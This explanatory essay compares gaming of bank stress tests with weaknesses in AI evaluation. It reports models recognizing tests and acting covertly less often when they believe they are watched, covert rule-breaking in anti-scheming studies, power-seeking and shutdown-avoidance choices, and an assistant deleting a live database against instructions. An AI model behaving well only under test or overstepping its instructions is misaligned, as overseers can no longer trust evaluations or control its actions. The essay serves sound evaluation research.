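Even the best of these models gave little warning before 2006. The test covered only loans that the companies already held, and more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007. The regulator could have included future loans, but the government's auditors advised against it in 2002 because any assumption about those loans would be speculative. The Federal Reserve's current test assumes that a bank's assets stay broadly unchanged, which avoids that guesswork but also leaves out any later move into riskier loans.

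Nobody updated the model, partly because the law required the regulator to publish the test in enough detail for anyone to run it, and each material change meant another round of public consultation. The companies also had powerful supporters in Congress, which controlled the regulator's budget. People still disagree about whether regulators should publish their models.

### Rising interest rates before the 2023 failures

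Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, invested much of its customers' money in long-dated securities. Those securities lost value when interest rates rose in 2022, and the bank failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

The Federal Reserve's main scenarios had rarely included a sharp rise in interest rates. According to a Bloomberg report in CU Times (2023), only those of 2013 and 2015 did, and in most of the others short-term rates fell steeply. All 31 banks passed the 2015 scenario, in which short-term rates reached 2.5% in a year and rose by almost three more points over the next two years. Actual rates rose faster, from 0.4% in March 2022 to nearly 5% a year later.

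In the severe scenario for 2022, published weeks before the Federal Reserve began raising rates, the ten-year government bond yield fell to 0.7%. The actual yield rose to 3.88% by the end of that year, according to Mises Wire, a free-market advocacy site. The American Bankers Association noted that mortgage rates in the scenario peaked at 3.8%, and that some actual financial conditions were already tighter than the scenario's. Mises Wire also points out that the baseline scenario, in which yields rose to 2.5%, might have done banks more harm than the severe one.

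But Silicon Valley Bank did not take the test, so a better scenario would not have revealed the bank's weakness. Its average assets reached the $100 billion threshold only at the end of 2021, and Fortune (2023) reports that newly eligible banks had two to three years to prepare. A 2018 law that the bank's executives had lobbied for had raised the threshold from $50 billion.

The risk was not latent either. A Federal Reserve review found that the bank had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. In April 2022 its managers responded by changing an assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank. They also removed hedges against rising rates, which the review says they did to maintain short-term profits.

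Supervisors could have acted without a stress test. Federal Reserve OIG (2023) concluded that examiners should have looked closely at SVB's exposure to rising rates. In initial findings from September 2026, an independent review blamed a "culture of risk aversion" and diffuse decision-making among supervisors, not deregulation (Law360, *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*).

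The main scenario still leaves out rising rates. Bank Director's *Dispatches From the Last War* pointed out that rates fell again in the 2023 test, whose results came out after the bank failures. That year the Federal Reserve also tested the eight largest banks against rising rates, but a poor result carried no penalty. It has since tried a scenario that combines recession with high inflation, again without using it to set capital requirements. In the main scenario for 2026, both short-term and long-term rates fall. The failed test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was better in this respect, because the law required one version with falling rates and another in which the ten-year yield could rise to 75% above its recent average.

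### The model between the scenario and the loss

Even a well-chosen scenario gives the wrong answer if the model used to turn it into losses is no longer accurate. Under the same scenario, halving every probability of default would cut the invented bank's losses to $2.25 billion, so it would make a profit through the recession. Doubling the probabilities would raise the losses to $9 billion and leave the bank insolvent.

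Errors of that size are plausible. If unemployment rose as it does in the 2026 scenario, Fritsch and Prescott's oldest estimate for car loans implies about twice as much default risk as their newest. The Federal Reserve uses different models, but it also has to estimate the same kind of relation from past data. The pandemic showed that the resulting forecast can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

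A harsher scenario can compensate for a model that underestimates every kind of loss, but not for one that omits a source of loss. It also takes the model further from the data it was fitted to.

### When the scenario never happens

Defenders of stress tests reply that a test can be useful even if its scenario never occurs and its loss figures are wrong, partly because capital can absorb any kind of loss. If the invented bank holds an extra $3.3 billion because of a recession scenario, that money can also cover losses from fraud, a cyberattack or rising interest rates. Barr says that large US banks have raised their capital ratios from roughly 5% to 12% or more since the financial crisis, and that stress tests directly contributed. Other rules also became stricter in those years, so the tests' share of the increase is unclear.

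To prepare for a test, a bank also has to collect detailed data on its loans, which helps it find out what it owns and lets supervisors compare it with other banks. In 2026, among banks that make commercial property loans, projected losses on those loans ranged from 3.6% of balances at Barclays's US business to 17.9% at HSBC's. Even if the model overstates or understates all these losses by the same proportion, supervisors can still use the ranking to decide which banks to examine first.

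But the ranking applies only to the scenario supervisors chose. A bank with few loans and many long-dated bonds would be among the safest in a recession with falling interest rates, but it could be among the first to fail if rates rose.

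## What happens when the tested party can prepare for the test?

A stress-test result is a proxy, because supervisors want banks that could survive a recession but measure a projected capital ratio under particular scenarios and models. A bank that knows those details can raise the ratio without becoming safer, and it has reason to try because the result helps determine how much capital it must hold. Tests of AI models have a similar weakness, though a model can end up prepared for a test without anyone intending it.

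### Hedges that worked only in the test

In the late 2010s some US banks bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the stress test. According to Barr, the hedges reduced projected losses by billions of dollars at some banks. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely. But the banks would have had to keep renewing them as the economy got worse, and they would soon have become too expensive.

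The invented bank from the stress-test example has $60 billion of risk-weighted assets. If it buys a three-month contract that pays $600 million in the test's recession, and the test counts the payment, its lowest capital ratio rises by one percentage point. When traders put the chance of that recession at 1 in 100, a fair price for the contract is about $6 million. Once they raise their estimate to 1 in 4, renewing the contract costs $150 million, and a bank that is already losing money might well let it lapse.

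Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. The gaming occurred while the Federal Reserve kept parts of its models private, so partial secrecy had not prevented it. The current dispute is partly about how much more banks would game the test if they could see the full models.

### The rules of September 2026

On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6 to 1 to invite public comment every year on its stress-test scenarios and on major changes to its models, and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging starts in 2028 so that it uses only results from models that have already been through public comment.

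Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls by 2 points in one year's test and by 4 points in the next. The old rule based each year's buffer on that year's decline, while the new rule bases the second year's buffer on the average of the two declines, 3 points. The additions for dividends and the 2.5-point minimum stay the same. The table extends the example to four years, once with fluctuating results and once with steadily worsening ones.

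| Year | Fluctuating result | Two-year average | Worsening result | Two-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | n/a | 2 | n/a |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |

*美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article by 鲍 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the Federal Reserve expects its changes to reduce yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially affecting their overall level. Averaging two consecutive years' results should halve the swings if results scatter independently around a stable level. The old requirement moved by the full difference between one year's result and the next, while the average moves by half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years before.

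Averaging does no harm if the fluctuations are noise, but if the bank is becoming riskier, it keeps the requirement half a point too low each year, which is $300 million for the invented bank. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that averaging would make requirements slightly stricter at present, because the projected fall in capital shrank from 2.8 points in the 2024 test to 1.6 in 2026. The delay from averaging would start to matter when that trend reversed.

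### Barr's objections

Barr, who cast the only vote against the rules, had made ten objections to the original proposal in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), several of them about gaming. Banks that can read the models will probably buy more of the assets that the models treat too leniently. They may also temporarily improve their balance sheets just for the test. If many banks find the same lenient treatment, they will all hold the same assets, much as the quantitative funds did before August 2007.

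Barr also expects the models to go out of date. Banks keep creating new products, and a model that needs a long public review each year can't easily keep up. He cites the frozen model for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a precedent. He thinks banks would neglect their own risk models and keep less capital above the requirement, so the test would give "illusory comfort". If the board later decides that disclosure was a mistake, banks will still know what it disclosed.

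Barr also said that the board's proposed new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about 1 percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The board's proposal said that a new revenue model would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model relied on the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, which gives banks a reason to make those estimates optimistic.

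The Federal Reserve released the 2026 scenario for comment before the scenario's start date. Another governor, Lisa Cook, warned in *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) that this gave some banks time to reshuffle their securities and reduce their projected losses. The board's decision to leave buffers unchanged in 2026 limited the damage.

### The case for open models

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argues that banks should be able to see the rules they have to follow. The stress test sets a legal requirement worth billions of dollars to a large bank, and in Reg Report's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment* (2025) she defended the proposals to open the test to comment as a matter of due process. Trade groups had made a similar argument when they sued in December 2024, complaining that the test was opaque and asking the Federal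 Reserve to put its models and scenarios out for comment.

In a 2024 speech, Bowman had already called for less volatility in stress test results, which she said changed too much from year to year (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed’s Bowman shares outline for improving bank stress tests*, 2024). The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest US banks, cites research suggesting that this volatility is inherent in such tests, because different modelling assumptions can lead to significantly different results. If the results depend that much on the modeller's choices, people outside the Federal Reserve have a fair claim to see those choices and the reasons for them.

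Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If a model wrongly treats a bank's insured loans as uninsured, a bank that cannot see the model learns only that its projected loss is higher than it expected. If it could see the model, it could point to the error. Bowman used this argument in February 2026 to defend leaving the buffers unchanged, saying the delay would let the board correct deficiencies in its models (Reg Report, *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests*, 2026). Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, saw the decision as the stagnation he had predicted, because it left banks with requirements based on out-of-date risks.

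Barr replies that banks were already informed, because the Federal Reserve published a description of its methods every year and phased in major changes over two years. He also expects comments to work as a "one-way ratchet", since banks will object to errors that raise their requirements but not to errors that lower them. For example, a model might have five errors that each overstate losses by $100 million and five that each understate them by the same amount, so that its total is exactly right. If banks report only the first five and the Federal Reserve fixes them, every correction is justified, but the model now understates losses by $500 million. Academics and public-interest groups could report the other five, though they have less data and less money at stake.

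The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test is evidence both for and against publication. The duty to publish the test discouraged updates, but publication also allowed Frame and colleagues to rerun the model seven years after the takeover and find its faults. The new process has no record yet because the Federal Reserve has not set a requirement using models that have been through it.

### German banks and their own models

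There is good evidence that banks respond to a model when their capital requirements depend on it. From 2007, German banks could ask to use their own estimates of default risk to set the capital they held against loans. Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied what happened to those estimates in *The limits of model-based regulation* (2022).

Supervisors approved banks' models one loan portfolio at a time. For several years, a firm could therefore have loans from two banks that both estimated its chance of defaulting within a year, when only one bank's estimate was yet being used to determine that bank's required capital. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that determined required capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not.

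The banks' default estimates were also lower than actual default rates. From 2008 to 2012, the estimates averaged 1.8% for loans where they determined capital requirements, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of those loans defaulted each year. For loans where the estimates didn't affect capital requirements, they averaged 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% defaulted. The error was worst for the loans the banks rated safest, where the average estimate was 0.06% and 0.53% defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these portfolios by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

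The banks charged higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, which suggests they knew about the risk. But managers don't seem to have simply marked the numbers down, because estimates for existing borrowers didn't change significantly when they began to determine capital. The underestimate was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, because the new rule changed the banks' incentives and the models then performed worse. The models that determined capital were, if anything, slightly better at ranking borrowers, so a supervisor who checked only the ranking would have missed the underestimate.

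The German result is stronger evidence about models that banks control than about models they can only read. A US bank can't change the Federal Reserve's estimate of default risk, but it can choose loans whose risk that estimate understates. The result is most relevant to Barr's complaint about revenue projections that rely on the industry's own figures.

### How predictable the US test already was

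Banks may have been able to roughly predict their stress test results without the Federal Reserve's models. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared projected losses for 18 large banks, by bank and type of loan. The correlation was 0.96 between the 2012 and 2013 tests and 0.99 between the 2013 and 2014 tests.

Those figures partly reflect bank size, because a bank with ten times the loans will have far larger losses every year. Losses as a share of each type of loan were still fairly predictable, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.74, or 0.84 and 0.90 without one extreme value for Goldman Sachs. Share prices also did not react significantly to the 2014 loss rates, as one would expect if investors had learned little from them.

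More surprisingly, the second of the two stress scenarios used in 2014 provided very little new information. Each scenario specified 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so the two could have hurt different banks in different ways. But nearly every bank's losses in one were close to a straight-line function of its losses in the other. At Bank of America, for example, losses on all seven types of loan were a little more than 25% higher in the harsher scenario.

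Banks can complain of volatility even when results are this predictable, because a small percentage change in projected losses can cause a much larger percentage change in the buffer. The invented bank loses $4.5 billion on its loans in the test, and its capital ratio falls by 3.3 points. If next year's projected loan loss is 10% higher, the extra $450 million increases the fall to about 4.1 points. Before dividends are counted, that raises the buffer by almost a quarter.

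Glasserman and Tangirala accept that a predictable test still has some value, since banks have to invest in measuring their risks. They mainly worry that banks will optimize for one particular hurdle and create new risks that are harder to detect. Their data are from 2012 to 2014, so they can't show whether that happened later.

### Leaked benchmark questions

AI developers measure their models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with known answers. *Benchmark leakage*, also called contamination, occurs when those tasks or their answers get into a model's training data. This can happen without cheating, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where people post benchmark questions.

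If a model can solve 60% of new problems but has memorized the answers to a quarter of the benchmark, it will score

25% × 100% + 75% × 60% = 70%

The extra 10 points disappear as soon as someone asks it a new question.

One way to measure leakage is to write a new test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote problems to match the style and difficulty of a popular maths benchmark. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate the benchmark's questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorized those questions. But many of the leading models of the time showed little sign of this.

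### Models that recognize a test

New questions don't help if a model behaves differently whenever it is being tested. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how it behaves. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

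Developers now report on this in *system cards*, which describe a model's abilities and risks. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes preliminary testing by Apollo Research, an independent evaluation group. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of this, Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

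Recognizing a test is harmless if the model would have done the same thing anyway. The trouble comes when it wouldn't. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 0.1% of tasks it takes for tests and in 5% of the others, and recognizes 90% of tests. The measured rate is

90% × 0.1% + 10% × 5% ≈ 0.6%

If the tested party rarely suspects a test in real use, the true rate there is close to 5%, about eight times the 0.6% measured in testing. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 0.6% estimate more precise.

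There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, they found that the models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested. Some of the improvement might therefore not carry over to real use, though the experiment can't show how much.

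All these signs are imperfect. Testers mostly rely on what a model writes in its reasoning, and a model may treat a task as a test without mentioning it. It may also note the possibility and then ignore it.

### How far the comparison with banks goes

A bank that buys a macro hedge and a model that behaves well only in tests both get scores that overstate how well they would do under other conditions. The gap is latent because every measurement is taken under conditions in which they score well. Repeating the same test makes the gap more likely, whether the bank's managers study the test or developers keep adjusting a model until it passes.

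A bank's managers prepare for a test on purpose. They read the rules, work out what a lower requirement is worth and decide what to buy. An AI model's test-specific behaviour may simply come from training. If developers reward good behaviour mostly in artificial tasks, the model can learn to behave well in tasks that look artificial, without any intent to deceive. Fines and public criticism can change what a bank's managers do, but they can affect a model only through its developer, who may not know that the problem exists.

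Every bank knows when it is taking a stress test, so the supervisor can hide only the details. An AI model might recognize a question as a test from how it is written, even if it has never seen the question before. But testers can run the same model thousands of times, varying one detail at a time to see whether its behaviour changes. Supervisors can't do this with a bank, although they can rerun their own calculations.

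### Hidden, rotating and delayed tests

Keeping the scenario or questions secret is the most direct protection against preparation, but it prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, which is Bowman's objection. A secret test also becomes less reliable with repeated use if developers see the scores. Suppose a developer tries 30 versions of a model on a hidden test of 500 questions, and each version would get 60% right in the long run. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If the scores are independent, the highest of the 30 will be about 64.5% on average, even though the developer has seen none of the questions. In practice the versions would share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

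Changing the test each year makes it harder to prepare for any one version. Glasserman and Tangirala suggest using different kinds of scenarios, or many more scenarios. But this makes results harder to compare and less stable. A bank might lose 2 points of capital in a recession with falling interest rates and 4 points if rates rise. If supervisors alternate between those scenarios, the bank's requirement swings from year to year. If they average the two results, the requirement is steady but based on 3 points, which is too little if rates rise. Counting the worse result each year would avoid that shortfall but raise the requirement. The new rules do this for one part of the test, according to 鲍. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sudden market shocks a year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.

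As a compromise, the Federal Reserve could delay publishing each scenario and model until after the results, so that outsiders could check the work but banks could not prepare for that year's test. Any mistakes outsiders found would be too late to affect that year's result unless the Federal Reserve was willing to revise it. Banks could also use what they learned the following year if the models stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues similarly withheld their new maths problems at first to keep them out of training data. Each time old questions are released, someone has to pay for new ones.

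Another approach is to make the test result matter less. Barr would stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead fix the buffers by regulation, at 2.5 points for most banks and more for the largest trading banks. Supervisors could then change scenarios freely, and banks would gain less by gaming them. He concedes that requirements would fit each bank's risks less closely. Cook favours keeping the main test and adding exploratory scenarios that do not directly set requirements. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, see advantages in simpler rules such as a *leverage ratio*, which bases required capital on the size of a bank's assets, regardless of their risk. Banks then have no risk estimate to manipulate, but they need as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan, which can encourage them to choose the loan.

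Lower stakes would help less with AI models. A developer has less reason to train a model for a test when the score has no consequences, but the model may still detect that it is being tested.

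## What do agent evaluations measure beyond average success?

Most evaluations of AI agents report the share of tasks the agent completes. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that several prominent benchmarks calculate this share from a single attempt at each task, under ideal conditions. Newer evaluations repeat each task, reword the instructions, make tools fail, or try to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in a test. These evaluations reveal much that the average leaves out, but they mostly test conditions close to those the agent already handles.

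### Success on every attempt

If an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task and its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

Two metrics describe repeated attempts at a task. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. Both are averaged over tasks. pass@k suits work such as programming, where someone can test several attempts and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, proposed pass^k for jobs in which the agent must succeed every time.

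Here are two invented agents with the same average.

| | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A has a 90% chance on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| Agent B always completes 90% of tasks and never the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

B's owner can find out which tasks B fails and give them to a person, but this isn't possible with A, which might fail any task on any day.

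If a tester runs a task n times and c runs succeed, the unbiased estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Four successes in five runs give a pass^3 of 4/10, or 40%. Cubing the observed success rate of 80% gives 51%, and that shortcut is too high on average.

Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. In *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-step tasks in software products, Kimi-K3 had the highest average success rate of 11 models, at 73.8%. It completed 87.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 58.8% all three times, so its results were mixed on about 29% of tasks. If its chance of success had been 73.8% on every task, it would have completed only 40% of them all three times. Many of its failures therefore came from tasks that it rarely or never completed.

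The choice of metric can also change how far apart agents seem. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) reports that scores on another benchmark, APIFlow-Bench, span 7 percentage points when agents need at least one success in five attempts and 44 points when they need five out of five.

These repeats hold the task and its environment fixed, so an invoice agent that never confirms bank details would have a pass^8 of 100% as long as its database stayed correct.

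### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also changed the agents' surroundings. They treated reliability as several separate properties, as engineers do in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and code, and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks from *τ-bench*. The other 24 were left out because other researchers had found errors in them.

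Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. They also ran the tasks with three kinds of change:

- five rewordings of each instruction, with the typos and sentence fragments of real users
- altered interfaces, in which "flight_number" might become "flightNumber" and 14:00 might become 2:00 PM
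- faults such as timeouts and server errors, injected with probability 0.2

After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and another model, GPT-4o, checked the record for broken rules.

The main formula for consistency uses p̂, the share of the five runs that succeeded on a task:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. Constant failure counts as consistent because the metric is meant to be separate from ability. With only five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run still scores 0.2 on average.

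The other formulas are

robustness = accuracy with the change / ordinary accuracy, capped at 1

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

where c is the stated confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Its consistency part also includes how similar the agent's actions and costs are from run to run.

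By this measure, reliability rose only a little over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely any on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The agents tended to pick the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

Agents became better at estimating their overall success rate, but not reliably better at telling which tasks they would fail. That second ability improved on the airline tasks, but on GAIA it showed no clear gain and fell in some of the newest models. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence estimates its average perfectly, but its owner can't use those reports to decide which results to check.

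Errors in a benchmark can distort these scores. When the researchers dropped the 24 faulty airline tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent, because a wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve, so wrong answer keys probably don't explain the inconsistency.

The study used only two benchmarks and one *scaffold* (the program that connects a model to its tools) for each. Its total also weights the separate scores equally, which may not suit every use. For example, a company that wants new ideas from an agent may not want the same answer every time. The separate scores are therefore more useful than the total, which is not a general grade for a model.

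### Rare harm and the safety score

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because averaging would hide rare harm. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still score well overall. They would treat safety as a requirement that an agent has to meet regardless of its other results.

But their safety score is also an average. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of tasks scores 0.99 (1 − 0.01 × 1), and so does an agent that commits one of the lowest severity in 4% of tasks (1 − 0.04 × 0.25). The scale also stops at 1, so two violations with the top rating count equally even if one does a thousand times more harm.

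The counts by severity are more informative. The newest models broke far fewer rules on the airline tasks, and severe violations were rare. The most common problem for every model was a wrong charge or refund. However, each model had only 130 ordinary runs (26 tasks with five runs each). By the rule of three, a model with no severe violations in 130 runs could still commit one in about 2% of runs.

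In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have revealed this weakness before release, but they matched the incident to metrics afterwards and did not test the assistant.

### A ceiling on the fault and interface tests

Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or interfaces changed. Scores were lower when the instructions were reworded, especially on GAIA, which Rabanser and colleagues found counterintuitive. They caution that their tests cover only some of the changes agents face. The tests did not include restructured databases, new tool versions or new document layouts.

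The fault test may also be milder than its fault probability of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the testing program itself retries a failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%. If the real program works this way, only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent, and an agent that makes 20 calls has a 35% chance of seeing any errors.

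Most of the faults are also easy to notice, such as a call that times out or returns an error message, an empty response or garbled text. The interface changes preserve the meaning of the data. Neither test includes a tool that returns a wrong answer that looks normal, as a corrupted supplier database would, so an invoice agent could get full marks on both tests and still pay the wrong accounts.

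A ceiling of this kind could mean that agents have become good at handling technical trouble or that the tests are too easy to separate good agents from bad ones, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

### Will more capable agents be reliable anyway?

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that better models will fix unreliability. An agent that always succeeds is also consistent, and it can accurately express complete confidence every time.

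This argument partly holds for consistency. An agent with 90% average success can have a pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, from 43% if its failures are spread evenly across tasks to 90% if it always fails the same tasks. At 99% average success, the range is only 92% to 99%, so there is much less inconsistency left to measure.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. They expect the gap to last because developers keep writing harder benchmarks. Until it closes, two agents with equal accuracy can differ in ways that matter to an owner, as agents A and B do. An agent that completes 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but a poor choice to run unattended.

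Their other reply is that high accuracy on a benchmark does not show how an agent would perform if the inputs changed. This reply is stronger because it would hold even for an agent with a perfect score.

### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

A failure that occurs once in a million tasks has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 tasks, but a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a deployment of a million tasks. Running more tests soon becomes too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rate of such failures from smaller tests.

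In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for near misses among queries that had received safe answers. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that got a safe answer once might get a harmful one on another try. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability*. A tester can measure it by sampling many answers, or calculate it for one specific answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token. Testing 1,000 queries this way gives 1,000 probabilities even if none of the original answers was harmful, and the queries with higher probabilities are the nearer misses.

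To extend these numbers to a larger set of queries, the method uses *extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assume that for high scores

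ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the score that only one query in n would exceed. On this line, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is 2/3, and for simplicity two measured points determine the line.

| Riskiest query in | −ln p | Elicitation probability | Source |
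|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But a million queries of the same kind would probably include one that gets a harmful answer about once in 15 tries.

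Small risks also add up over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86%.

In the main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking how to make the substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

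The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Average absolute errors were still below 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny.

The forecasts were more accurate in some other settings. When the team sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and forecast how often it would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The average error there was 5 percentage points. However, these were multiple-choice questions, and an agent on a long task might act differently. No forecast went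 beyond 1,000 times the size of the test, while popular models handle billions of queries.

### Estimating one-in-a-billion outputs

A few months earlier, Wu and Hilton (2024) had studied a narrower problem, *low probability estimation*, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The task is to estimate how often a model will output a particular token when given random inputs of a specified kind, such as strings of Spanish words. They chose tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model. To find the true probabilities, they ran small models of one, two and four layers on more than four billion inputs.

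One approach was *importance sampling*, which tests dangerous inputs more often than they occur and then corrects for it. Suppose an unusual kind of input makes up one in a million real cases, and a tester makes it one in ten. Each failure on it then counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. If 10,000 tests produce 500 such failures, the estimate is

500 × (1/100,000) / 10,000 = 1 in 2,000,000

The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, works without finding a failure. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to it and calculates how often activity drawn from that distribution would produce the rare output. The better version split each recording into two parts and combined parts from different inputs, which turned 65,000 recordings into about four billion artificial ones. This works well only if the two parts are close to independent.

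To compare methods, Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Importance sampling had the lowest loss, followed by the recombining method, and both beat ordinary random testing.

That ranking depended partly on how they handled estimates of zero, which have infinite loss. They adjusted every method's output with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities, which a developer testing a real model would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it gave an estimate of zero, just as a test that found no failures would.

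The recombining method avoided estimates of zero but usually overestimated the probability. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, just as a one-in-a-million chance can be split into six successive one-in-ten chances. It was less biased, though its errors varied more from token to token. It generally performed better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, while the recombining method did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A developer therefore has to decide how bad a missed danger would be before choosing an estimator.

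All this work concerns single tokens from very small models. An agent's worst failures would involve many steps and the outside world, and Wu and Hilton say the methods have yet to be extended to such behaviour.

### Training a model so that its failures can be forecast

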